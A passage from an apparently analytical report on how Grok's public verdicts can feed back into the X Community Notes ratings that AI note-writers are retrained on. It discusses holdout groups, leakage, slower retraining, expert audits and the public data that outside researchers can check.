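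The method weakens as answers spread. Suppose the hidden group feels some share of the influence that a public answer would have had, because the same verdict has reached them by other routes. Retraining on the hidden group then settles at these forecasts:

| Share of the influence that leaks | Forecast after repeated retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| All | 0.75 |

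An imperfect holdout still removes most of the distortion if leakage is moderate. Leakage is probably greatest for famous claims, because Grok's verdicts on them appear in many threads and in the press. It also grows as volunteers pick up general views on a subject from Grok, and hiding its answers to particular claims can't undo that. Even without leakage, the AI learns what unaided volunteers would approve, including their mistakes.

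### Slower retraining

Retraining less often slows the loop but does not change the value it approaches. The running example takes eight rounds to come within one percentage point of 0.75, which is eight months with monthly retraining and eight years with yearly retraining. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to measure the AI's influence.

X has shown that it can pause updates for measurement. Miller and colleagues made no updates to the Community Writer's code and models, or to the feeds, from 2 to 29 June 2026, so that they could measure one stable system.

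Some processes would continue to respond to the crowd after a model was frozen. The Community Writer would still filter drafts by recent verdicts and delete notes according to live votes, and Grok would still revise Collaborative Notes. A full pause would have to stop these processes too, and would leave AI programs repeating mistakes that raters had already pointed out.

An older model can avoid outdated facts by searching for current evidence, though it may misjudge which new rumours people want checked. Developers could also keep a fixed set of notes from before March 2025, when Grok began answering in threads. Grok's public answers could not have influenced those notes, but they cover old news and become less representative every year.

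### Audits against expert judgement

Since calibration to the crowd can't reveal steering, an audit needs a standard from outside the loop. Experts would check a random sample of notes against the evidence without seeing each note's status, its author or Grok's verdict. The study of 205 vaccine notes described earlier shows that outsiders can do this with public notes.

One audit gives only a starting point. To learn whether the share of inaccurate notes had doubled from 3% to 6%, researchers would need to check about 750 notes in each of two audits. If two experts each spent half an hour on every note, one audit would take 750 hours of work. A platform could afford this, but a university team would find it hard to repeat every few months.

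The sample must include notes that never reached the public. If Grok wrongly defends a post and raters then keep a correct note from being displayed, an audit of displayed notes will miss the error. The sample should also include posts without any note, or the audit can't detect subjects that the feeds neglect.

Experts don't always agree either, as the professional fact-checkers in the study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand did not. An audit should therefore report disputed cases separately instead of forcing a verdict on each.

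Auditors could publish error rates by subject and type of writer while raters continued to decide what X displays. The auditors wouldn't need the power to overrule the crowd, and some users would object if experts had it.

### What outsiders can check on X

X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, so outsiders can check whether the verdict on a note follows from the votes and how another formula would change it. Chuai and colleagues used these to recalculate scores for displayed notes, and De and colleagues ran the first phase of the code on the entire history of Community Notes in less than a day.

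The data also allow fairer comparisons between writers. Li and Bakker found 663 posts on which some people had rated every note, so they could compare how the same people rated AI and human notes. Those raters resembled the full group in leniency and viewpoint. Researchers can also inspect the Community Writer's prompts and filters.

Selvam and colleagues point out that manipulators can use the published code and ratings to predict, at almost no cost, how the formula will respond. They still favour keeping both public, because open data made it possible to find the weakness and design the new filter.

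Outsiders can't tell what influenced a vote. They can see when a rater marked the burglary note as helpful and when Grok replied in the thread, but not whether the reply had appeared on that rater's screen or whether the rater had asked a chatbot in private. Contributor IDs are anonymous, so researchers can't match someone's votes to the questions that person asked Grok in public.

X could publish a field with each rating showing whether Grok's answer had appeared on the rater's screen before the vote. Outsiders could then correct holdout results for raters who saw the answer anyway, and check whether Grok's readers repeat its errors. The field would not cover answers from chatbots outside X. It could also help someone identify a rater on a post that few people had viewed, so X might have to omit it for those posts.
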